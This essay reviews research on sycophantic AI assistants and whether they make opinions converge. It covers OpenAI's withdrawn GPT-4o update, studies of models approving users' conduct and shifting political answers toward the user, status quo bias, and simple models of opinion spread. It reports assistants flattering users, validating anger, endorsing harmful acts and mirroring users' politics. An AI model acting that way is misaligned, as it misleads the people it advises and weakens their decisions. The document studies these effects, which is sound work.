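In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

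OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy can increase this way without any rater changing their mind. In the example of the tenant's letter, if other changes halved the accuracy bonus for reply B from 0.3 to 0.15, the share of agreeable replies would rise from 27 to 62 percent.

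The reviews before launch failed for a related reason. A model that has learned to please users will naturally do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

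This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping one. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. According to the same statement, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a single training decision could change how it advised all of them.

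### Sycophantic or complacent?

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that "sycophancy" is the wrong word, because a sycophant flatters somebody to gain an advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. The Greek word probably meant a person who "showed the figs", an informer against illegal fig exports. Its meaning has changed a great deal since, but it has always described a person with a purpose. Germani and Spitale would call models "complacent", meaning that they go along with what users tell them because training favours agreement over correction.

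Germani and Spitale also argue that complacency is easier to measure than sycophancy. Researchers could record how much a reply changes with the user's wording, how often a model lets a false premise pass, and how often it corrects an error without being asked. But researchers who study sycophancy already measure much the same things, so the new name would change few results. The term "complacency" suits a model that overlooks a false premise, but it fits poorly when a model actively urges an angry user to act on impulse.

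They have a stronger point about responsibility. Developers can make a model agreeable by accident or deliberately, to keep users coming back, and the model may behave identically in both cases. Finding out whether the developer intended the agreement therefore requires studying the company. "Sycophancy" remains the usual term, and it does little harm as long as it describes only the model's behavior.

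### What memory adds

Many assistants store facts about their users, which might give them more to agree with. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, recruited 38 students from 11 American colleges. For two weeks the students sent their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each, to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then chose ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all ten writers to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have sent them, then gave them to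 five models.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short profile based on that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority verdict of three human judges about 82 percent of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with conversation history | Change with profile |
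|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 (OpenAI) | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A profile contains less information than the history behind it, yet in three models it raised agreement much more. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied the profile, mattered more than the facts about the student. Two other results fit this explanation. Agreement didn't depend on how well a model understood the student's personality, and even unrelated conversations with no personal details raised it by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. So agreement depends on more than what an assistant remembers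 about its user. Some models agree more when they are given almost any text, and some agree much more when a developer tells them to personalise their answers.

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy on each of ten political subjects. Students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation was to their own views. Giving the models a student's history made no significant difference on average. But students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer when the model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing. Claude described the politics of 45 percent of students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71 percent. These assistants could therefore tailor political content only to users whose politics they had guessed, although they could approve of almost anybody's conduct.

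The researchers couldn't access the companies' own memory features, so they built a simple substitute, and all the conversations came from one model. Penn State's press release, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, claims more than the experiment showed. It warns of less accurate replies, but the researchers measured approval and political slant. They compared answers with and without background, and did not track whether agreement grew from week to week.

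### How often do assistants take the user's side?

The best-known measurement compares 11 models with human advisers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a gap in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models approved in about 87 percent of the replies that took a clear position, and people in 39 percent. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a gap of 48 points. Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49 combines these requests with posts from a Reddit forum. The researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate there was zero, and a percentage increase over zero cannot be calculated. The Decoder, a technology news site,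 correctly reads the chart for general advice as showing gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model.

On the Reddit posts, the models judged the writer not at fault in 51 percent of cases. They also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, again counting only replies that took a clear position.

Most replies were unclear, so leaving them out matters a great deal. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the counts needed to include every reply to the general requests for advice.

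| Reply to a general request for advice | Average of 11 models | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Openly approves of the user's action | 25% | 12% |
| Openly disapproves | 3% | 19% |
| Neutral, or approves only by implication | 72% | 68% |

Counted this way, the models still approved about twice as often as people, although two of the 11 (Mistral-7B and Qwen) approved at about the human rate or slightly below it. The difference in criticism was larger, with people openly disapproving in about one reply out of five and the models in about one out of thirty. For most users, then, the main effect of asking an assistant instead of a person may be hearing fewer objections.

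The human replies came from advice columns and popular Reddit comments, whose writers address an audience and have no friendship to protect. The user's friends might be gentler, so the gap between an assistant and the people it replaces could be smaller than this comparison suggests.

A model could also approve often because it is lenient, without favouring whoever is asking. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested which explanation fit. They took 1,591 Reddit conflicts in which the forum had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. A model with consistent standards should clear one party and blame the other. On average, the 11 models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of the conflicts.

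Models varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both parties in 15 percent of conflicts, GPT-5 in 22 percent, GPT-4o in 40 percent and Llama-8B in 68 percent. Some of this may be reasonable, because each retelling gives only one party's account, and a fair-minded person who heard only that account might also clear that party. When the models could answer freely, they also accepted both parties' framing in 76 percent of conflicts. In such cases the assistant does mirror each user, supporting opposite accounts of the same quarrel.

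### Are assistants becoming more agreeable?

Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests. The most recent broad comparison is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They wrote two opening messages, leaning opposite ways, for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

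Their measure includes which arguments a model raises, unlike a count of approving replies, so it comes close to the selective use of facts that Ellul described. The chatbot in their main experiment, which was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. It still mentioned many opposing arguments, and in that experiment it drew people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

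The comparison of 102 models covers only first replies, so it doesn't show what happens in long conversations or with memory switched on. Rankings also depend on the test. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found Gemini the least sycophantic of their models and GPT-4o much worse, while an earlier study found the reverse. OpenAI said it had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and GPT-5 cleared both parties about half as often as GPT-4o. But it was also the most likely of the 11 models to leave a user's doubtful assumption unchallenged.

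Whether companies will make assistants more agreeable depends partly on what users want. Two studies seem to conflict on this, but they made different comparisons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than replies from an assistant that took the other side, and were 13 percent more willing to come back. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one that already tended to agree with them, and thought it less useful. People may want an adviser who is mostly on their side but dislike one who agrees too much. Companies would then have little commercial reason either to remove sycophancy or to add more, which would fit the flat trend.

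## Do assistants give everyone the same political answers?

Assistants mostly give everyone the same political answers, but a user who states strong political views can change the answer a good deal. When real people ask ChatGPT about an election from their own accounts, the information it has stored about them tilts the answers only slightly toward their party. In tests with scripted partisan users, some models' answers shift by several points on a ten-point scale.

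Two quantities matter here. One is the distance between the default positions of different assistants, since people use different products. The other is how far a single assistant adjusts to the person asking. On a scale from 0 to 10, a simple way to write the adjustment is

answer = default position + m × (user's view − default position).

If m is 0, every user gets the default answer, and if m is 1, each user gets their own opinion back. With a default of 5 and an m of 0.25, users at 1 and 9 get answers of 4 and 6. Each answer is one point closer to the user's opinion than the default is, but the two answers are only 2 points apart, while the opinions are 8 points apart.

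### How alike are the defaults?

Before Sweden's election in 2026, researchers gave Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral writing tasks on 107 political issues, such as whether to nationalise schools. They used 77 kinds of task, from analyses to social media posts, and compared about 148,000 texts with the Swedish parties' positions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), no party benefited, and five of the models usually produced texts near the political middle. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

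A model's answers can average out as centrist if it stays neutral on every issue, or if it sides with the left on half of them and the right on the other half. GPT mostly stayed neutral. The two patterns would give readers quite different answers to agree with.

The models' apparent politics also depend on the test. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one audit that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Language can matter too. In another study the paper cites, Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English.

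Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports on an analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant. One of the six was Grok, which its developer, xAI, has presented as an alternative to assistants it considered too progressive, so at least some of the variety is deliberate. However, *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) put questions from environmental surveys to 31 models and found no systematic link between the models' attitudes and their origin or size.

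Models also resemble one another on requests that have nothing to do with politics. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different companies' models often gave very similar replies. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the replies were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". This doesn't show that the models share political opinions, but it does suggest that someone who consults a second assistant gets a less independent answer than they might expect.

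### The Financial Times test

Burn-Murdoch made a strong claim for convergence in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis published by the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He had the main chatbots discuss politics and society with simulated users whose profiles were based on survey data. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

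Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, on average, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. For most people this meant a small push in one direction. But Grok's replies also drew conservative hardliners toward the centre, and the other three drew people away from the far left. Burn-Murdoch reports that the pull away from both extremes remained when the chatbots knew a user's politics, and after he accounted for partisans preferring different chatbots.

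James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). The "users" were language models. Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80 percent of the weight on the user's starting opinion and 20 percent on the chatbot's response. He justified the weights with a study of persuasion published in *Science*, but the models in that study had instructions to persuade people, and Rosen-Birch says the results don't support a general shift of 20 percent.

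This criticism is right about the size of the effect. If a chatbot answers 5 to all of the five people who rated a tax at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the formula moves their ratings to 1.8, 3.4, 5, 6.6 and 8.2. The standard deviation falls by exactly a fifth, from about 2.8 to 2.3, because the formula assumes that people move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's answer. No real person changed their mind in this analysis, so we can't use it to estimate how much anyone would.

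The direction is more robust, because any positive weight on the chatbot's response would move hardliners toward the middle, as long as the response is less extreme than they are. If the chatbot had repeated each user's view exactly, the same formula would have produced no change. The finding therefore shows only that the chatbots' answers differed by company and that hardliners got answers milder than their own views. The milder answers are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody can give a more extreme answer to a person who is already at the end of the scale.

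Rosen-Birch also accuses the article of ignoring sycophancy. That is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch did check for it, but the check depends on how well a language model can imitate a partisan. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The models' answers varied less than the respondents' did. Simulated hardliners may likewise argue more mildly than real ones, which would give a sycophantic chatbot milder views to agree with.

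Another dispute is about what counted as extreme. The blogger at From Arse to Elbow discussed the data with Burn-Murdoch online and concluded in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) that the survey questions were chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, so the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If that is correct, the chatbots were moderating ordinary partisans, and the analysis provides little evidence about radicals. The blogger also objects that opinions still formed two humps after the nudge instead of a single peak in the middle. But if everyone moves a fifth of the way to the same point, we should expect two humps that are closer together.

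### What changes when the assistant knows the user's politics?

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied this in ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. They opened three new accounts for three personas, one with typical Republican views, one with typical Democratic views and one with none. The two political personas had opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes but never named a party. The researchers entered these opinions through either ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions on other subjects.

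The answers varied with the inferred politics by both routes. The Republican persona's answers used "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic persona's used "democracy" and "global" more often. The two most similar sets of answers were those for the neutral persona and the Democratic persona with custom instructions, which suggests that the default was nearer to the Democratic side. With three accounts and eight questions, the study can show that such tailoring happens but is too small to measure how common or how large it is.

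ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when the researchers repeated their opinions ten times. It saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion only after they discussed the issue with it over eight messages and gave reasons.

Timoneda's audit is much larger, with 7,500 conversations across six models. He preregistered it, publicly fixing the main choices before collecting data. Scripted users differed only in the political identity they revealed. The abortion conversations used five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each user chatted for seven turns, giving their view along the way, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

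| Model | Abortion answers that took no position | Average score when it took one, from the lowest to the highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Too few answers outside one group |
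| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

The models differ most in how often they take a position. GPT took one with nearly everyone and shifted it toward the user's views. Gemma never took one. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The wide ranges for DeepSeek and Grok describe only the minority of their answers in which they took a position.

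Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing either. Such answers still matter for conformity. If a conservative and a liberal both ask about abortion and get the same balanced answer, they receive the same arguments with the same omissions. Timoneda left these answers unscored in his main analysis, so his scores don't measure how similar they were.

An average score can hide how a model treats different users. Timoneda points out that a model could average 5 on the abortion scale by refusing to answer anyone, by always endorsing a compromise, or by mirroring its users, supporting abortion to liberals and opposing it to conservatives.

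He also asked about a harmless topic, pineapple on pizza, and every model moved toward the user's taste. The models that hold back on abortion can therefore mirror users, and developers probably trained or programmed them to hold back there. On climate change and Nazism, which have settled answers, five of the six models kept the same position for every user. Grok moved furthest toward the views of climate sceptics. It also adjusted its answers on gun control to suit the users, though they hadn't mentioned it.

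The restraint was weaker earlier in the conversation, when a scripted user was still stating their views and no direct question had been asked. DeepSeek's and Mistral's replies leaned further toward the user with each statement. By the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. A single-question audit would not detect this shift.

These users were unusually forthright, and Timoneda queried the models directly instead of through the apps that most people use. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, run by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the four days before the American midterm elections of 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's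 own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They repeated each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Two language models then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), with no indication of which answers were personalised.

With memory on, the slant of the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. If both parties' supporters saw a shift of that size, memory would widen the gap between their answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This doesn't measure how far anyone's opinions moved. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial difference in sources or tone.

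These results are preliminary, and turning memory off doesn't make users anonymous, because the model often still has their name and rough location. But they are the best evidence available on what real users receive, and they show far less personalisation than the scripted tests. The difference is probably partly due to the questions, since asking where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corruption leaves less room for a political slant than demanding a verdict on abortion. Many people's stored conversations may also contain little about politics.

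### Which users get more agreement?

Studies differ on whether models favour the left or the right, partly because they measure different things. Timoneda cites Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models accommodate conservatives more than liberals when users state their identity. In Timoneda's own test, most models, but not Claude and Grok, accommodated liberals more.

GPT's answers on abortion show how one model can fit both descriptions. Its default answer, given with no information about the user, scored 6.79. Its answers to strong conservatives averaged 4.82, about 2 points below the default, and the highest average for any group, on the liberal side, was 8.40, 1.6 points above it. So GPT's answers shifted slightly more for conservatives. But liberals still got an answer close to their own view, while conservatives got a compromise, because the default was already on the liberal side.

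A model might also respond to the reasons people give, not just to their conclusions. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) separated reasons from conclusions in nearly 150,000 simulated conversations. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user would both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. The models accepted the left-leaning users' arguments more often, even when both users defended the same position. The researchers found the same tendency when they rebuilt 5,376 real debates from the website Debate.org.

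This bears on whether assistants spread a common style of reasoning, because two people who agree could bring different arguments to an assistant and find that it endorses only one of them. But the study tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, which aren't the assistants that most people use. The preference was also easy to change. When the researchers trained models further on articles from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia, it could largely disappear or reverse.

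Such reversals happen in commercial products too. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A lean that changes between releases is unlikely to have the slow, steady influence that Ellul described, unless the changes keep going in the same direction.

### A preference for what already exists

News outlets reported in October 2026 that six chatbots backed a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent of the time when it was new. The finding comes from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, in *Environmental Research Communications*. Their university, the University of Waterloo, describes the study in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), and ScholarPeer's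 *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives more detail on its design.

In one dilemma, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would lose 1 percent of the emissions savings. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios like this, each with a new-policy and an existing-policy version, and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent. That made 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses in all. A separate model sorted the responses, and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

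ScholarPeer estimates that the average odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans as for new ones. The overall rise from 34 to 70 percent would give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The estimate is probably higher because it compares similar dilemmas, whereas pooling easy and hard ones makes the effect of the wording look smaller. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so on this measure the chatbots were much more alike than they were on abortion.

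A preference for existing arrangements is more relevant to integration propaganda than a left-wing or right-wing lean. An assistant with a fixed left-wing lean would support the existing order in one country and unsettle it in another, while one that favours whatever exists would support it in both. Its position would also change with the law. It would advise against the turbine pause before the government adopted it and defend the pause afterwards.

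This preference is also easier to combine with agreeableness. A partisan lean will eventually contradict half the users, but most people live by the existing arrangements and won't notice a reply that takes them for granted. Electric cars are a possible example. According to the University of Waterloo, chatbots were more likely to recommend one to a user from Norway, where electric cars sell very well, than to a user from Canada. But in both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. Such advice would keep people in each country close to their existing habits without making the two countries alike.

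Similar caution appears when people ask for ideas. UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* describes a study in which chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly proposed mild measures, such as cleaner technology and public education. Their answers avoided questioning endless economic growth and put the blame on governments far more often than on businesses. These omissions are the kind of selection Ellul described.

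Some of the preference for existing policies could have innocent explanations. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and changing it takes time and money, so a careful human adviser might also hesitate. The chatbots may also favour inaction in general. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people do, and keeping a policy usually requires no action. Researchers could separate a preference for inaction from a preference for existing policies by testing a new policy that takes effect automatically unless somebody stops it. Sycophancy could also contribute, since a staffer who mentions an existing policy may seem to support it.

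Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the preference in recipes or in advice on home heating, and they call a related result on cars tentative. The turbine staffer also hadn't declared an opinion. If a user was already determined to change a policy, an agreeable assistant would have a reason to support the change and a reason to resist it, and the study doesn't show which it would do.

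## When would agreeable assistants make a population converge?

Agreeable assistants would make a population converge if their replies pulled everyone toward the same position, however gently, and people consulted them often enough. Agreement weakens this pull, because a reply that only repeats the user's opinion doesn't change it. But agreement may also lead people to give more weight to the rest of the reply. A small model shows when each effect outweighs the other.

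### A small model of repeated advice

Suppose again that an assistant's reply lies somewhere between the user's opinion and its own default position, on a scale from 0 to 10:

reply = s × user's opinion + (1 − s) × default position.

Here s is the degree of mirroring (called m earlier), from 0 for none to 1 for pure repetition. After reading the reply, the user moves a fraction a of the way toward it. All the values of s and a below are illustrations, not estimates.

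The reply is closer to the default than the user is, by a share 1 − s of the distance between them. The user covers a fraction a of that gap, so each consultation leaves

new distance from the default = old distance × (1 − a(1 − s)).

Everyone's distance shrinks by the same factor. The distances between users therefore shrink by that factor too, and so does the standard deviation.

Suppose a = 0.05, so that a user moves a twentieth of the way toward each reply, and everyone consults the assistant 50 times on the same question. With no mirroring (s = 0), the spread of opinion falls to about 8 percent of its original size. At s = 0.8, about 61 percent of the spread remains. At s = 1, opinions don't change, however often people ask.

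The s = 0.8 case comes closest to what Ellul had in mind. If the default is 5, a user at 1 gets a reply of 1.8, which sounds like agreement. The user moves to 1.04, a change that neither the user nor a pollster would notice. After 50 such replies the user is at 2.6, and someone who started at 9 is at 7.4.

The default determines where people converge but not how fast. If the default were 7 instead of 5, the spread among people who started at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would still fall to 61 percent of its original size, but their average would rise from 5 to 5.8.

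### When agreement earns trust

So far, people have given a reply the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. Suppose instead that they give more weight to replies that agree with them, so that a = 0.05 × (1 + 3s). A blunt assistant (s = 0) still moves people a twentieth of the way toward its reply. The reply of an assistant that mirrored completely (s = 1) would get four times that weight, but it wouldn't move people because it would match what they already believed.

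| Degree of mirroring (s) | Spread left after 50 consultations, weight fixed | Spread left if agreement raises the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 1/3 | 18% | 3% |
| 2/3 | 43% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Convergence is now fastest at s = 1/3, where the pull on each user, proportional to (1 + 3s)(1 − s), peaks. Moderate agreeableness could therefore make a population more alike than either bluntness or pure flattery would. In this example, an assistant could mirror its users up to s = 2/3 and still bring them together at least as fast as a blunt one (s = 0).

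The result depends heavily on the number 3. If we replace it with k, a little mirroring speeds up convergence only when k is greater than 1, which means people give a completely agreeable assistant more than twice the weight they give a blunt one. Otherwise, more mirroring always means slower convergence. However large k is, convergence is fastest when s is below one half.

Some evidence suggests that agreement earns trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that participants had more confidence in both the competence and the integrity of a sycophantic assistant. But trust ratings don't measure how far people's views move toward an assistant's reply.

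A more recent experiment had less simple results. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini and three others with instructions ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. On one benchmark, the objective version agreed with users' stated views 55 percent of the time, the ordinary version 72 percent and the most sycophantic version 90 percent. Two hundred people then each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, but they trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one.

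If that pattern holds generally, trust stops rising at about the agreeableness assistants already have. Making them blunter would reduce their influence somewhat, and making them more flattering wouldn't increase trust but would mean they told users less that they didn't already think.

Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. The extra trust and the extra mirroring may have cancelled out, as they do in the table when s is 2/3 and the assistant moves people exactly as far as a blunt one. But it could also be that short conversations hardly move anyone, or that about 50 people per version are too few to detect a difference.

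Agreement could also increase convergence by bringing people back more often. Doubling the number of consultations has almost the same effect as doubling the weight of each. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that agreement made people 13 percent more willing to return. If that meant 13 percent more consultations, each with the same weight as before, the spread left at s = 0.8 would be only slightly smaller, at 57 percent instead of 61.

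### Exaggeration and rival assistants

An assistant might return the user's view in a stronger form (s above 1). With s at 1.2, a default of 5 and the original weight of 0.05, a user at 3 gets a reply of 2.6. Each consultation widens the spread by 1 percent. After 50 of them, people who began at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are at about 0.1, 1.7, 5, 8.3 and 9.9, and the standard deviation has risen from 2.8 to 3.7. The person in the middle hasn't moved, because they had no leaning for the assistant to exaggerate. An assistant could therefore push people apart on questions where they have strong views and make them more alike on questions where they have none.

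Two assistants with different defaults produce two clusters. Suppose half of a population uses an assistant with a default of 3, the other half uses one with a default of 7, and neither assistant mirrors. Each half gathers around its assistant's default, and the standard deviation settles near 2, which is half the distance between the defaults. The standard deviation therefore falls if people began spread out between 1 and 9, but rises if they all began between 4 and 6. Some mirroring would slow the change without altering the final spread.

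Who ends up in each cluster depends on how people choose an assistant. If opponents of a policy choose the assistant at 3 and supporters choose the one at 7, the clusters are the old camps with less disagreement inside each. If people use whichever assistant came with their phone, two people who both began at 5 can end up 4 points apart.

### Anchors, limits and other people

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarises three classical models of how opinions spread. In the first, people average their neighbours' opinions until they all agree. In the second, they stay attached to the opinion they started with. In the third, they listen only to opinions fairly close to their own, which can leave several separate clusters of opinion.

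In the small model, users never talk to each other, drift back to their old views or dismiss a reply as absurd. The model also represents people's positions but not their certainty, and it assumes 50 consultations on a single question, which is a lot given how rarely most people bring up politics.

Attachment to old opinions greatly limits convergence. Suppose that after each consultation, family, work and newspapers pull the user 5 percent of the way back to where they started. The spread of opinions stops falling once this pull balances the assistant's. With a blunt assistant, it settles at 50 percent of its original size instead of heading toward zero. With s at 0.8 and the weight fixed, it settles at 83 percent. The version with extra trust and s at 1/3 still homogenizes most, but it leaves 43 percent of the spread instead of 3 percent.

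An agreeable assistant can make opinions converge more than a blunt one if people ignore replies too far from their own views. Suppose users ignore any reply more than 2 points from their own opinion. A blunt assistant with a default of 5 then has no effect on the people at 1 and 9, and about 90 percent of the spread remains after 50 consultations. With s at one half, the person at 1 gets a reply of 3, which is just close enough to consider. Everyone now moves, and only 28 percent of the spread remains. This effect doesn't require users to trust the agreeable assistant more.

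Users might also recognize the flattery and correct for it. Conlon and Schwardmann include a formal model in which an AI sees some evidence and shifts its message toward each user's existing view. Suppose two users are at 3 and 7, the evidence points to 5, and the AI sends them messages of 4 and 6. If the users expect this shift, they can both work out that the evidence points to 5. If each then moves a quarter of the way there, the gap between them falls from 4 to 3. If they instead take the messages at face value and move a quarter of the way toward them, the gap falls only to 3.5. If the AI shifted its messages by 2 points and neither user noticed, the gap would stay at 4.

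So people who know that an assistant flatters them can converge more than people who don't. This doesn't fit well with the idea that integration propaganda works best when nobody notices it. Users may not notice the default, which would help convergence, but they converge less when they don't notice the flattery.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which an AI edits the posts that people write to one another. Each edited post expresses an opinion between the writer's own and a neutral point, as the reply does in the small model. Readers mix the posts they see with the opinion they started with, then write posts of their own, so a small bias compounds. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of editing.

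That result is about the average opinion, but the same equations also describe the spread. If everyone reads everyone else equally, the AI moves the whole population without bringing its members any closer together, because they were all reading the same average anyway. If two camps read only their own side, the AI does bring them closer, because it is the only influence they share. Suppose that people give a weight of 30 percent to their starting opinion, and that an edited post keeps 80 percent of the writer's view. The gap between the camps then settles at 68 percent of its original size, whereas without the AI it would not close at all.

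A simulation of 50,000 group discussions gives some support to this. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) had language models play groups of people who debated 50 controversial statements over seven rounds, with or without an assistant. A neutral assistant changed the average rating by 0.123 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people, and by 0.069 in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another away from the middle and that a neutral assistant interrupts this.

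The most influential assistants were given a description of the user, such as their religion, and told to agree or disagree. Assistants that agreed after seeing only the user's last answer had little effect, as the small model would predict for a mirror. An assistant with only a description must guess what such a person thinks, so it might pull people with similar backgrounds toward the same stereotype. The study doesn't test this, since it reports changes in average ratings but not in their spread.

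### Would personalised models keep people different?

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out a similar problem for writing style. They represent a style as a list of probabilities, such as how often a writer uses particular words or constructions. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes. After every use of a language model, the writer moves part of the way toward a mixture of that preferred style and the model's style. If λ (lambda) is the model's share of the mixture, the writer eventually settles at

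settled style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style.

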